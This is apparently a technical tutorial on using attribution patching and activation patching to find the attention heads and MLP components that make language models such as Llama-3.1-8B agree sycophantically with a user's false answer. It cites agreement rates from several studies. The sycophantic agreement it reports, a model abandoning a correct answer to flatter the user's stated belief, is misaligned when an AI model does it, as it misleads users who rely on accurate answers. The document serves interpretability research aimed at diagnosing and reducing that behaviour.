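# Attribution patching for finding the model components behind sycophantic agreement

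## Sycophantic agreement, model components and activation patching

Sycophantic agreement occurs when a language model that would have answered correctly instead gives the false answer the user has stated. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give the example of a four-option question whose correct answer is (D), helium. The model answers D when the prompt contains only the question, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". The two prompts differ only in that added sentence, so something inside the network must carry its effect to the answer. Attribution patching quickly estimates which parts of the network do this. It approximates activation patching, a slower method that tests the parts one at a time.

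The failure is common in small models and persists in large ones. Chen and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with eight billion parameters, answers correctly even when the options are reordered. On 32.8% of them, at least one false opinion flipped the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four frontier models and found that all of them still shift toward a user's false claim. On average, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. These averages don't measure sycophancy alone, because in half of the questions the model started out wrong and the user suggested the correct answer.

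Researchers disagree about why models do this. The usual explanation is that training on human ratings rewards agreement. Shapira and colleagues object that models also follow false claims from textbooks, experts and search tools, and that they follow the user about as often when only a private grader will see the answer. They interpret this as the model giving unsupported assertions too much weight as evidence. The definition above concerns behaviour, so it holds under either explanation.

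### What the term leaves out

Researchers also use "sycophancy" for several other behaviors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models gave warmer feedback on a poem when the user claimed to have written it, backed away from a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. They measured cases like the helium example separately, as answer sycophancy.

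Praise can accompany sycophantic agreement without being part of it. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model that calls the user brilliant and then confirms the answer. By adding vectors to the model's internal state, they could raise the rate of false agreement while barely changing the rate of praise, and vice versa. They also distinguished sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, where the user is right. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because a model that cannot work out 18 − 12 may repeat the user's answer without being sycophantic.

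Matters of taste fall outside the definition because the model has no correct answer to abandon. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used statements of this kind, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". "Are you sure?" is a harder case, because the model may well replace a correct answer with a false one, but the user hasn't named a rival answer. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of pushback depends on largely different parts of the network from stated opinions, so an experiment that pools the two would average over two mechanisms.

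### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream, a way of looking at the network that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the 8B model the vector has 4,096 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family. It starts out representing the token itself and then passes through 32 layers, each of which adds to it twice:

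$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(h'))$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream entering the layer, LN is a normalisation step that rescales it, and Attn and MLP are the layer's two blocks. Each block reads the current vector and adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it, so an experimenter can replace one contribution with another.

The attention block consists of heads that work side by side, 32 per layer in the 8B model. A head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query, and the vector at every position up to and including the current one by two further matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that position. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive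 weights that sum to one: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, the head computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

and an output matrix converts the weighted mix of values into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream. Queries and keys thus settle where the head looks, and values and the output matrix settle what it copies. In the helium case, a head at the final token might put most of its weight on the "(B)" in the user's sentence and carry some trace of it forward.

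An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It computes many intermediate numbers, called neurons, from the residual stream, passes them through a nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. The 8B model has 14,336 neurons in each layer. In this report, a component is a part of the network whose activation (the numbers it outputs on a given prompt) an experimenter can replace. Attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all components.

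After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token by one more matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Chen and colleagues end every prompt with the opening of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token has to be the letter of an answer. The logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the user's letter then shows which of the two answers is more probable. This logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. At +2, the correct answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the user's answer, and at −2 the ratio is reversed.

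The gradient of the logit difference with respect to any number inside the network is the rate at which the logit difference changes when that number changes slightly and everything that doesn't depend on it stays fixed. One backward pass, which runs the calculation in reverse from the output, gives the gradients for all internal numbers at once. Because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, estimates based on it can be wrong for large ones.

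### Activation patching

A head's output may change when the user states an opinion without affecting the model's answer, since later components may not use the change. Activation patching tests for an effect by intervention. It needs two runs on the same question, a plain run without a user opinion and an opinion run with the user's false belief added. Chen and colleagues' procedure for attention heads is as follows.

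1. Run the model on the plain prompt and store what each head adds to the residual stream at the final token. Record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the opinion prompt and record the logit difference again.
3. Run the opinion prompt once more, but at one chosen head discard the output at the final token and insert the stored output from the plain run. Let all later layers recompute from there.
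4. Record the new logit difference and see how far it has moved back toward the plain run.
5. Restore the head and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next one.

Chen and colleagues express the result of step 4 as a fraction. If $\Delta$ is the logit difference, the effect of a head is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run, and patching one head brings it to −1. The patch has recovered 1 of the 5 lost units, an effect of 0.2. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, 1 means it undid the whole effect of the opinion, and a negative value means it pushed the model further toward the user's answer. Each head's score is its average effect over many questions, and the heads are ranked by score.

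Patching can also go from the opinion run into the plain run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and the direction described above denoising. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore the original behaviour, while noising shows which ones the model needs to keep it. If two heads carry the same opinion signal and either is enough to tip the answer, restoring one may achieve little because the other still tips it, but corrupting just one may produce the full effect. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the gradient method, Nanda considers evidence of sufficiency much stronger than evidence of necessity. It is still only evidence about the contrast between two prompts. Anything the model does identically in both runs, such as parsing the question or recognising that it has to produce a letter, cancels out and gets no score.

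Path patching, a variant of activation patching that comes up repeatedly in work on sycophancy, restricts the intervention to a chosen route. Ordinary patching of a head changes the input of every downstream component, so a large effect does not show which of them used the change. In path patching, the experimenter lets the new output reach, for example, only the queries of one later head, and holds the other routes at their old values. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how Wang and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit in the small model GPT-2 and how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any number of paths.

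Ablation is cruder than patching. It sets a component's contribution to zero, as Chen and colleagues do, or to its average over many prompts, as Pandey does. Because the replacement doesn't come from a second run, anything else the head contributes is lost along with the opinion signal. A head that scores high under patching can therefore be a poor choice for ablation if the model also relies on it for ordinary questions, so Chen and colleagues use patching to find the heads that carry the opinion, and ablation to test whether switching them off reduces sycophancy without losing too much accuracy.

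### What an exact sweep costs

Step 3 takes the most compute because every head needs its own forward pass on every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 (80 layers of 64). Pandey patched every head in the 8B model on 150 prompt pairs, which comes to 153,600 patched passes. Doing the same on the 70B model would take 768,000 passes, each with about nine times as much arithmetic, so the total compute would be more than forty times as large.

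Exact patching is practical for smaller models, at least for attention heads at the final token. Chen and colleagues worked with three models of seven to nine billion parameters on a single 48 GB graphics card, and none of their jobs ran for more than four hours. Pandey, working alone with one or two 96 GB cards, ran exact per-head patching on three models of up to 8B and skipped it for every model of 32B and above. One appendix of the paper says such a sweep takes "over 50" GPU-hours per model and another says "over 100". The paper does not reconcile the two figures, but both are lower bounds, so they do not strictly contradict each other. A well-funded laboratory could easily spare either amount of compute, but Pandey's whole project used a few hundred GPU-hours, and a handful of sweeps would have doubled that. Pandey instead patched the top-ranked heads of the large models all together,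 which confirms that the group matters but does not show which heads in it are responsible for the effect.

Patching neurons, pairs of heads, or several token positions takes more forward passes than patching single heads at one position. The 8B model has 458,752 MLP neurons, each of which needs its own pass per prompt. It also has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and a full path-patching sweep would have to try the direct route between each pair. Pandey found patching between heads infeasible on Llama-3.3-70B. Patching each component at every token position multiplies the number of passes by the length of the prompt. In Nanda's example, patching each of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, an old model, at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes.

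Attribution patching estimates the effects of all those patches from two forward passes and one backward pass, by combining stored activations with gradients. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole estimate takes about as much as four, and Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold speed-up. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible experimenter would first patch each head across all positions, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. Even so, the method saves a great deal of compute in fine-grained work on large models.

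Nanda recommends using the estimate to draw up a shortlist, which exact patching can then check. The check removes false positives, so they do little harm, but it misses false negatives, which are heads with a large exact effect that the estimate ranks as unimportant. For sycophantic agreement, the question is whether a gradient estimate can replace the exact sweep without changing which heads the experimenter finds.

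## Choosing the prompt pairs and the measure of agreement

Patching scores only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which components it can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian translation locates those that track the language. Work on sycophancy has used four contrasts, each of which isolates something different.

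| Contrast | What stays the same | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion / false opinion | Question, options, opening of the reply | The user's sentence and the model's answer | Everything from reading the opinion to giving the user's answer |
| Correct opinion / false opinion | Wording of the opinion and the request | Whether the opinion is true | The model's reaction to a false claim |
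| Original labels / swapped labels | Question, option texts, absence of an opinion | The letter attached to the correct text | Retrieving the letter of an answer |
| First turn / second turn after pushback | Question and options | The model's earlier answer and the user's doubt | Withdrawing an answer |

Comparing no opinion with a false opinion follows the definition of sycophantic agreement most closely, because the plain run shows what the model would have answered by itself. Chen and colleagues use this contrast for single heads, and *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for whole layers. Its weakness is that adding the opinion also changes the letter the model has to produce, from D to B. A head that only fetches the letter of whichever answer the model favors can therefore score as high as a head that carries the user's opinion.

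Swapping the labels separates these functions. In the helium question, Chen and colleagues swap the letters of helium and hydrogen but leave the texts in place, so B becomes correct. The model's answer changes from D to B, as in the opinion run, but the user has given no opinion. A head that scores high in both contrasts probably retrieves answers, while one that scores high only when the user gives an opinion may carry that opinion. This control needs no new questions, so it is worth running alongside the no-opinion contrast.

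The opinion prompt also contains "(B)" one more time than the plain prompt, so a head that copies letters might also score highly. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 describe the wrong options in other words. For example, the user now believes the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". An automatic check rejected descriptions that gave the letter or shared a content word with the option.

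Pandey keeps an opinion in both prompts and varies whether it is true. The template is "I believe the answer to 'q' is {w/c}. Am I correct?", where q is a question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, w is a wrong answer and c is the correct one. For example, the user might believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney in one prompt and Canberra in the other. Components that respond only to the user having an opinion, or wanting it confirmed, behave the same in both runs and score zero. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than opinion. This is a good objection if the aim is to find how an opinion overturns an answer, but it matters less for Pandey's aim of finding whether the model registers the error at all. The two contrasts also suit different trivia questions. When a model says yes to both the Sydney user and the Canberra user, Pandey's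 runs may end in nearly the same output and leave little difference to trace, whereas Chen and colleagues' runs differ greatly when the user's opinion changes the model's answer.

The pushback contrast compares two points in one conversation. Chen and colleagues' first prompt stops just before the model gives its correct answer. The second continues through that answer and the user's reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and stops just before the model answers again. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same challenge on free-form questions. Because the user names no rival answer, the logit difference has to use the model's revised answer instead. This contrast is the least controlled of the four because the second prompt adds an earlier answer, a new turn and an expression of doubt at once. Chen and colleagues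 partly make up for this with a parallel conversation in which the user voices the same disagreement but then proposes B. Comparing the scores from the two conversations shows what naming an answer adds.

Small changes in wording also affect agreement. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced on average 13.6% more agreement with the false answer than "They believe", while the user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Chen and colleagues compared a chat model with its base model, which was not trained as an assistant. They replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)" for both models, because a base model has no settled convention for who "I" refers to.

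### Screening the questions

Wang and colleagues choose the user's wrong option at random and count agreement over all questions, which gives an average of 63.7% across seven models. That is a reasonable estimate of how often these models repeat a user's error. But patching needs a sample with less coincidental agreement, because many of the answers might have been wrong even without the user's suggestion, and a model picking among four options at random would agree 25% of the time.

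Chen and colleagues start with 2,476 questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They leave out subjects such as mathematics, where multi-step calculation probably relies on other mechanisms. Each question must then pass four screens.

1. **Correct alone.** Without an opinion, the correct letter has the highest logit. This excludes questions the model cannot answer.
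2. **Follows swapped labels.** When the correct option exchanges letters with a wrong one, the model prefers the letter now attached to the correct text. This excludes questions on which it has memorised a letter.
3. **Follows swapped contents.** When the two options exchange texts and the letters stay put, the model again follows the correct text. This excludes questions on which it favours a place in the list.
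4. **Yields to the opinion.** At least one wrong option, when the user states it, gets a higher logit than the correct answer. This excludes questions on which the model resists every false opinion.

The model has to pass both swaps for all three wrong options. Each swap catches a different shortcut. A model that always picks the last line and reads off its label would pass the label swap but fail the content swap. A model that finds the correct text but assumes the fourth line must be D would do the reverse.

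When several false opinions flip the answer, Chen and colleagues keep the one that gives the lowest logit difference. The procedure takes only ten forward passes per question, but it selects the pairs in which the model is most compliant. Their scores therefore explain how the model switches to the false answer, but provide little evidence about what lets Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct keep its answer on the other two thirds of the questions it can answer correctly.

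Free-form questions come without wrong options, so for TriviaQA, Chen and colleagues use the model's next-best guess as the user's answer. They use Claude Haiku 4.5 to check that this answer is plausible and really differs from the correct one. They compare only the logits of the first tokens, so they discard pairs whose answers begin with the same token.

### The normalised logit difference

The normalised logit difference, introduced above, is the amount of the logit difference $\Delta$ that a patch recovers, divided by the gap in $\Delta$ between the plain and opinion runs. Normalising changes how much each question counts in the average. Suppose $\Delta$ is +6 in the plain run and −2 in the opinion run, and patching a head raises it from −2 to 0. The head recovers 2 of the 8 lost units, which gives 0.25. On another question, $\Delta$ is +1 in the plain run and −1 in the opinion run, and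 patching the same head again raises it to 0. The head recovers 1 of the 2 lost units, which gives 0.5. The first question therefore counts twice as much as the second in an average of raw changes, but half as much in an average of fractions.

A few questions with a small gap between the two runs can dominate the average score. If $\Delta$ is +0.1 in the plain run and −0.1 in the opinion run, the denominator is only 0.2, so a patch that raises $\Delta$ by 0.3 scores 1.5. The screens make the denominator positive, since the model prefers the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the opinion run, but it can still be small. Requiring a minimum gap solves the problem, as does dividing the average recovery by the average gap. Within a single question, the denominator is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

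The two tokens in the logit difference must also stay the same in every run. In Pandey's template, "yes" is the right reply to the user who says Canberra and the wrong reply to the one who says Sydney, so a score defined as correct minus incorrect would change sign between the runs. Pandey avoids this by comparing agreement tokens with disagreement tokens.

### Why the logit difference suits gradients

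Exact patching works with any measure of the output, including a count of how often the model agrees. Attribution patching needs a measure with a useful gradient in the run that receives the patch. Suppose for simplicity that only the correct answer and the user's answer have appreciable probability, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct one. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\Delta$ is then $p(1-p)$, and the derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$.

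| Logit difference | Probability $p$ | Slope of $p$ | Slope of $\log p$ | Slope of $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.881 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1 |
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 1 |
| +6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

When the probability is near 0 or 1, it barely changes with the logit difference, so its gradient with respect to everything inside the network is close to zero. Suppose an opinion run has a logit difference of −6 and a patch brings it to 0, an even choice. The probability rises by about 0.50, but multiplying the starting slope by the shift of 6 gives an estimate of only 0.015. Log-probability avoids this problem at −6 but flattens out at +6, so it suits patches into the opinion run better than patches into the plain run. The logit difference works equally well in both directions. Nonlinear steps earlier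 in the network can still make its gradient inaccurate, but the final softmax adds no error.

The agreement rate has no useful gradient for attribution patching. Each answer counts as 0 or 1, so the slope with respect to an activation is zero except where the answer flips, and there it is undefined. The verdicts of a language model judge, which Genadi and colleagues use to grade free-form answers, have the same problem. Rates can hide effects even in exact experiments. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false opinion in Pandey's test set, and two kinds of ablation left the rate at 100%, but patching the selected heads still moved the logit difference by −0.31. The rate is still the right final check, because a shift in logits that never changes an answer makes no difference to the user.

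The preference for logit differences goes back to work on much smaller models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared measures on several tasks, including one in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives an object. Earlier research had found two heads that work against the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced a name in the prompt, they detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. This can happen when the correct answer already has a low probability. If that probability is 0.02, a head that raises the logit difference by 2 adds 0.11 to it, while a head that lowers the logit difference by 2 subtracts only 0.017. For sycophancy, heads of the second kind work against the user's false answer, so a measure that misses them shows mainly the heads that favor that answer.

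Later guidance is consistent with this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns against discrete or very sharp measures and recommends one that is roughly linear in the logits, either the logit difference or log-probability. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that taking a difference cancels the effect of components that promote both answers, such as a head that raises the logits of all four letters. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the normalised logit difference as standard practice.

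The logit difference ignores every answer except the two it compares. If patching a head lowers hydrogen's logit without raising helium's, the score improves even when the model then picks a third element. Recording the logits of all four answer letters shows whether this has happened.

Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, covers every token and doesn't require choosing a pair of answers. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends it for open-ended tasks but notes that it loses the direction of the change and can miss important components with a negative effect. Its gradient is also zero for every component when the plain run is compared with itself, because the divergence is then at its minimum of zero. An experimenter using attribution patching to patch into the plain run would therefore have to measure the divergence from the opinion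 run instead, or take the gradient at another point.

### Matching token positions

Adding an opinion makes the prompt longer, so tokens at the same position in the two prompts may not correspond. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by patching only the final token, which is the same in both prompts, so a head's output there has an obvious counterpart. But this method cannot show what happens at the tokens of the opinion itself. An MLP neuron that processes the user's "(B)" would get no score, even if a head later moved its output to the final token.

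To patch every position, the experimenter can add a neutral sentence to the plain prompt with as many tokens as the opinion. Zhang and Nanda follow the same principle when they replace key words with similar ones of equal token length. This removes the effect of length, but the contrast is now between an opinion and a neutral remark, so the questions have to pass the screens again with the new sentence in place. In a multiple-choice question, correct and false opinions that differ only in a letter already align token by token.

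The remaining option is to align the tokens that the prompts share and leave the opinion's tokens unpatched. This is easiest when the opinion follows the question. A transformer position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so activations before the opinion are identical in both runs. Only the tokens after the opinion need matching, counted back from the end. When the opinion comes first, as in Wang and colleagues' prompts, the activations of the whole question can differ. Software may not align the tokens correctly by default. The library described in *reward-lens* (2026) cuts the source activations to the length of the target and copies them in order from the start. That makes sense for its preference data, where two responses follow the same prompt, but it would copy activations onto the wrong tokens if an opinion were inserted partway through.

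Chat templates cause a less visible error. They surround each turn with special markers and line breaks, and a tokeniser may merge neighbouring whitespace into one token. If the experimenter tokenises the template and the opening of the reply separately and adds up their lengths, the calculated position can then be off by one. The code runs without complaint and reads the wrong token. Pandey therefore finds the measurement position in the tokens of the complete prompt. Two further checks are cheap:

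- Decode the token at the chosen position in both runs and confirm that it is the same.
- Replace the entire residual stream at that position after the last layer with its value from the plain run. The normalised logit difference must come out as 1, because the output at that position depends on nothing else.

### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts varies widely across published studies. To patch single heads, Pandey uses 30 pairs on two small models and 150 on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Nanda average their results over 500 prompts in the GPT-2 small task and use 145 pairs for factual recall. Chen and colleagues found only 12 usable examples of pushback for Gemma-2-9B and reported no head scores for that condition.

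A rough calculation supports that decision. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the ten strongest early heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average effect of about 0.12. If a head's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its average over 12 questions is 0.09, nearly as large as the effect. The standard error falls to 0.05 with 30 questions, 0.02 with 150 and 0.01 with 500. Thirty pairs may be enough to find the strongest heads, but ordering heads with similar scores takes a few hundred.

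Since attribution patching takes so little compute, the supply of usable questions is usually the tighter limit. Gemma-2-9B abandoned its correct answer under pushback on just 0.8% of the questions it could answer, so collecting 150 examples would take more than twelve times as many candidates. Loosening the screens would produce examples faster, but it would also readmit the guesses and memorised letters that the screens are meant to remove. Mixing different kinds of opinion to get more examples is also risky at this stage. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends narrow prompt sets for finding components and wide ones for confirming what they do. For sycophantic agreement, that means ranking the heads on one wording, then testing them on held-out questions with other wordings and answer formats.

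## Computing attribution scores from gradients

Exact patching treats the logit difference as a function of one head's output. Let $z$ be that output and $m(z)$ the logit difference once the later layers of the opinion run have recomputed with it. The experimenter wants to know $m(z_{\text{plain}}) - m(z_{\text{opinion}})$, and has to run the model again to get the first term. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this by following the tangent to $m$ at the point the opinion run has already reached:

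$$m(z_{\text{plain}}) \approx m(z_{\text{opinion}}) + (z_{\text{plain}} - z_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{z_{\text{opinion}}}$$

Subtracting $m(z_{\text{opinion}})$ from both sides leaves the attribution score, an estimate of how much the patch would change the logit difference:

$$s = (z_{\text{plain}} - z_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{z_{\text{opinion}}}$$

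The dot product multiplies the change in each entry of $z$ by the slope for that entry and adds up the results. The changes come from the two forward passes, and the slopes come from a backward pass through the opinion run.

One backward pass is enough for every head because all the patches start from the same opinion run. The pass calculates the slopes for earlier layers from those for later ones, so each slope accounts for how everything downstream responds. A head's score therefore includes both its direct effect, which reaches the output straight through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, which passes through later components.

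Nanda developed the method in an unfinished project at Anthropic and credits much of the work to his colleagues there. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a neural network to prune.

### A worked score

Suppose a head's output has only three entries.

| Entry | Opinion run | Plain run | Change | Gradient | Product |
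|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 1.35 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The score is 1.55. If the logit difference is +3.6 in the plain run and −2.6 in the opinion run, the gap is 6.2 and the head's estimated effect is 1.55 / 6.2 = 0.25. Restoring this head should undo a quarter of the opinion's effect. The logit difference would rise only to −1.05, so the model would still give the user's answer.

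The third entry contributes nothing because it is the same in both runs. An entry that changes a lot also contributes nothing if its gradient is zero, so a head whose output changes strongly in response to the opinion can still get a score near zero.

A positive score means that inserting the plain activation favors the correct answer, so the opinion had changed the head's output in favor of the user's answer. A negative score means that the opinion had changed the output against the user's answer, and that removing this change would make the model agree with the user more. This interpretation of the signs applies only to patches from the plain run into the opinion run.

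Scores of heads in the same layer add up to the score of the layer's whole attention output, but scores from different layers overlap, so the 25% is not a share of a fixed total. For example, if an early head carries the opinion to the final token and a later head reads it there, both heads' scores include the effect of the same signal.

### The procedure

For each pair of prompts:

1. Run the plain prompt. Store every head's output at the positions of interest and record the logit difference.
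2. Run the opinion prompt and do the same, keeping the intermediate values that the backward pass will need.
3. Run a backward pass from the opinion run's logit difference to get its gradient with respect to each stored output.
4. Subtract the opinion outputs from the plain outputs, multiply by the gradients entry by entry, and sum over dimensions and positions.

Then average over the pairs. In pseudocode:

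```
total = zeros(layers, heads)
gap = 0

for plain, opinion, correct, stated in pairs:
    z_plain, logits = forward(plain)
    m_plain = logits[correct] - logits[stated]

    z_opinion, logits = forward(opinion, keep_graph=True)
    m_opinion = logits[correct] - logits[stated]
    grad = gradient(m_opinion, with_respect_to=z_opinion)

    change = z_plain - z_opinion
    total += sum(change * grad, over=[positions, dimensions])
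    gap += m_plain - m_opinion

effect = total / gap
```

The last line divides the average recovery by the average gap, so questions with a tiny gap cannot dominate the score. The final-token design of Chen and colleagues has only one position to sum over. With several matched positions, the sum estimates the effect of patching the head at all of them together, and the separate terms estimate each position's contribution without extra computation.

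### What the estimate costs

For 1,024 heads and 200 pairs, exact patching takes 204,800 patched forward passes, plus 400 for the unpatched runs. Attribution patching takes 400 forward passes and 200 backward passes. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, attribution patching takes the equivalent of 800 forward passes, and exact patching takes about 256 times as much compute. This ratio grows with the number of components but doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

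This comparison somewhat overstates the estimate's advantage when the patches affect only the final token. Earlier positions don't depend on that token, so an experimenter can store their keys and values and recompute only the final position. For a 100-token prompt, this cuts the exact sweep's arithmetic to that of roughly 2,000 full passes. The shortcut helps much less with patches at earlier positions, and it doesn't reduce the number of separate patches. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, an older DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt.

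### What to score

Head outputs are the natural starting point for sycophantic agreement because their scores reflect both where each head attends and what it copies. The outputs at the final token can also be matched between the two runs.

Scoring queries, keys and values separately can show why a head's output changed. A query score estimates the effect of replacing the head's query at the final token of the opinion prompt with its query from the plain prompt. Kramár and colleagues score all three but also score the head output, since a query that is the same in both prompts gets a score of zero even if the head copies something different. This could easily happen with an added opinion, because a head might have the same query in both runs but more matching content to copy when the opinion is present. The keys and values of the added sentence have no counterpart in the plain prompt, so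 only the output score would reflect the difference. Gradients are also less reliable for queries and keys because these feed directly into softmax.

For MLP neurons, the best activation to use is the one after the nonlinear function. Exact patching gives the same result before or after that function, but the gradient estimate is left with one less nonlinearity to approximate. The method is a poor choice for whole layers because Kramár and colleagues expect larger components to behave less linearly, and an exact sweep of 32 layers takes only 32 passes per prompt.

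A sparse autoencoder offers another set of units. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. If a feature has strength $f$ and direction $d$, its score is the change in strength multiplied by the slope along that direction:

$$s_f = (f_{\text{plain}} - f_{\text{opinion}})\left(d \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right)$$

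Dictionaries can be very large, but most features are inactive at any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with only 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons. Exact patching of features can therefore remain feasible at larger scales than the size of the dictionary suggests.

The choice of unit also affects whether an average ranking describes individual prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two sizes of unit on six tasks and five models, using a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path. For each prompt they listed the top 10% of units, then kept the units that appeared on at least half of the lists. This shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's list when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

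Ablating the larger units (heads and MLP layers) selected for a task reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those selected for other tasks. Li and Subramani attribute this to overlap between the selected sets, mostly among MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers make up about 4% of the units but as much as 41% of a selected set. A search for the source of sycophancy should therefore rank heads and MLP layers separately, and use the swapped-label control to identify heads that retrieve answers whether or not the user states an opinion.

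### Scoring the connections between heads

A head's score doesn't show which later components use its output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, the connections between an earlier component and one input of a later one. They called this edge attribution patching. Let $u$ be the earlier component's output and $x_v$ the copy of the residual stream that only component $v$ reads. Patching from the plain run into the opinion run gives the edge the score

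$$s_{u \to v} = (u_{\text{plain}} - u_{\text{opinion}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{opinion}}$$

A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so a given change to that input has the same effect whichever of them caused it. The same gradient can therefore be used to score the component's connection to every earlier one. The experimenter puts the changes in earlier components' outputs in one matrix and the gradients for later components' inputs in another, then multiplies the two. This scores all of the roughly 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B without another pass through the model.

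Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the scores also show how the earlier head affects the later one. Suppose an early head carries the user's "(B)" to the final token. A high score for its edge to a later head's query would suggest that the opinion changes which tokens the later head attends to when retrieving an answer. As a check, Nanda notes that the scores of all edges into an input, including the one from the token embedding, should add up to the input's own score. His implementation holds the normalisation factor fixed to make this work.

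Syed and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score, kept the highest and compared them with circuits researchers had already worked out for three small tasks. On two of the three tasks, their method recovered the known edges better than ACDC, an automated search based on exact patching. This supports using it to find candidates, though the known circuits are incomplete and the scores matched exact patching less well. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, Hanna and colleagues later replaced the single gradient with an average of gradients along a path.

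### Which run supplies the gradient

The gradient must come from the run that receives the patch. To estimate what happens when an opinion activation enters the plain run, the experimenter reverses the subtraction and takes the gradient in the plain run:

$$s_{\text{reverse}} = (z_{\text{opinion}} - z_{\text{plain}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{z_{\text{plain}}}$$

Kramár and colleagues mainly patch in this direction, which tests whether the model needs the original activation. A head that promotes the user's answer now has a negative score, because inserting its opinion activation lowers the logit difference.

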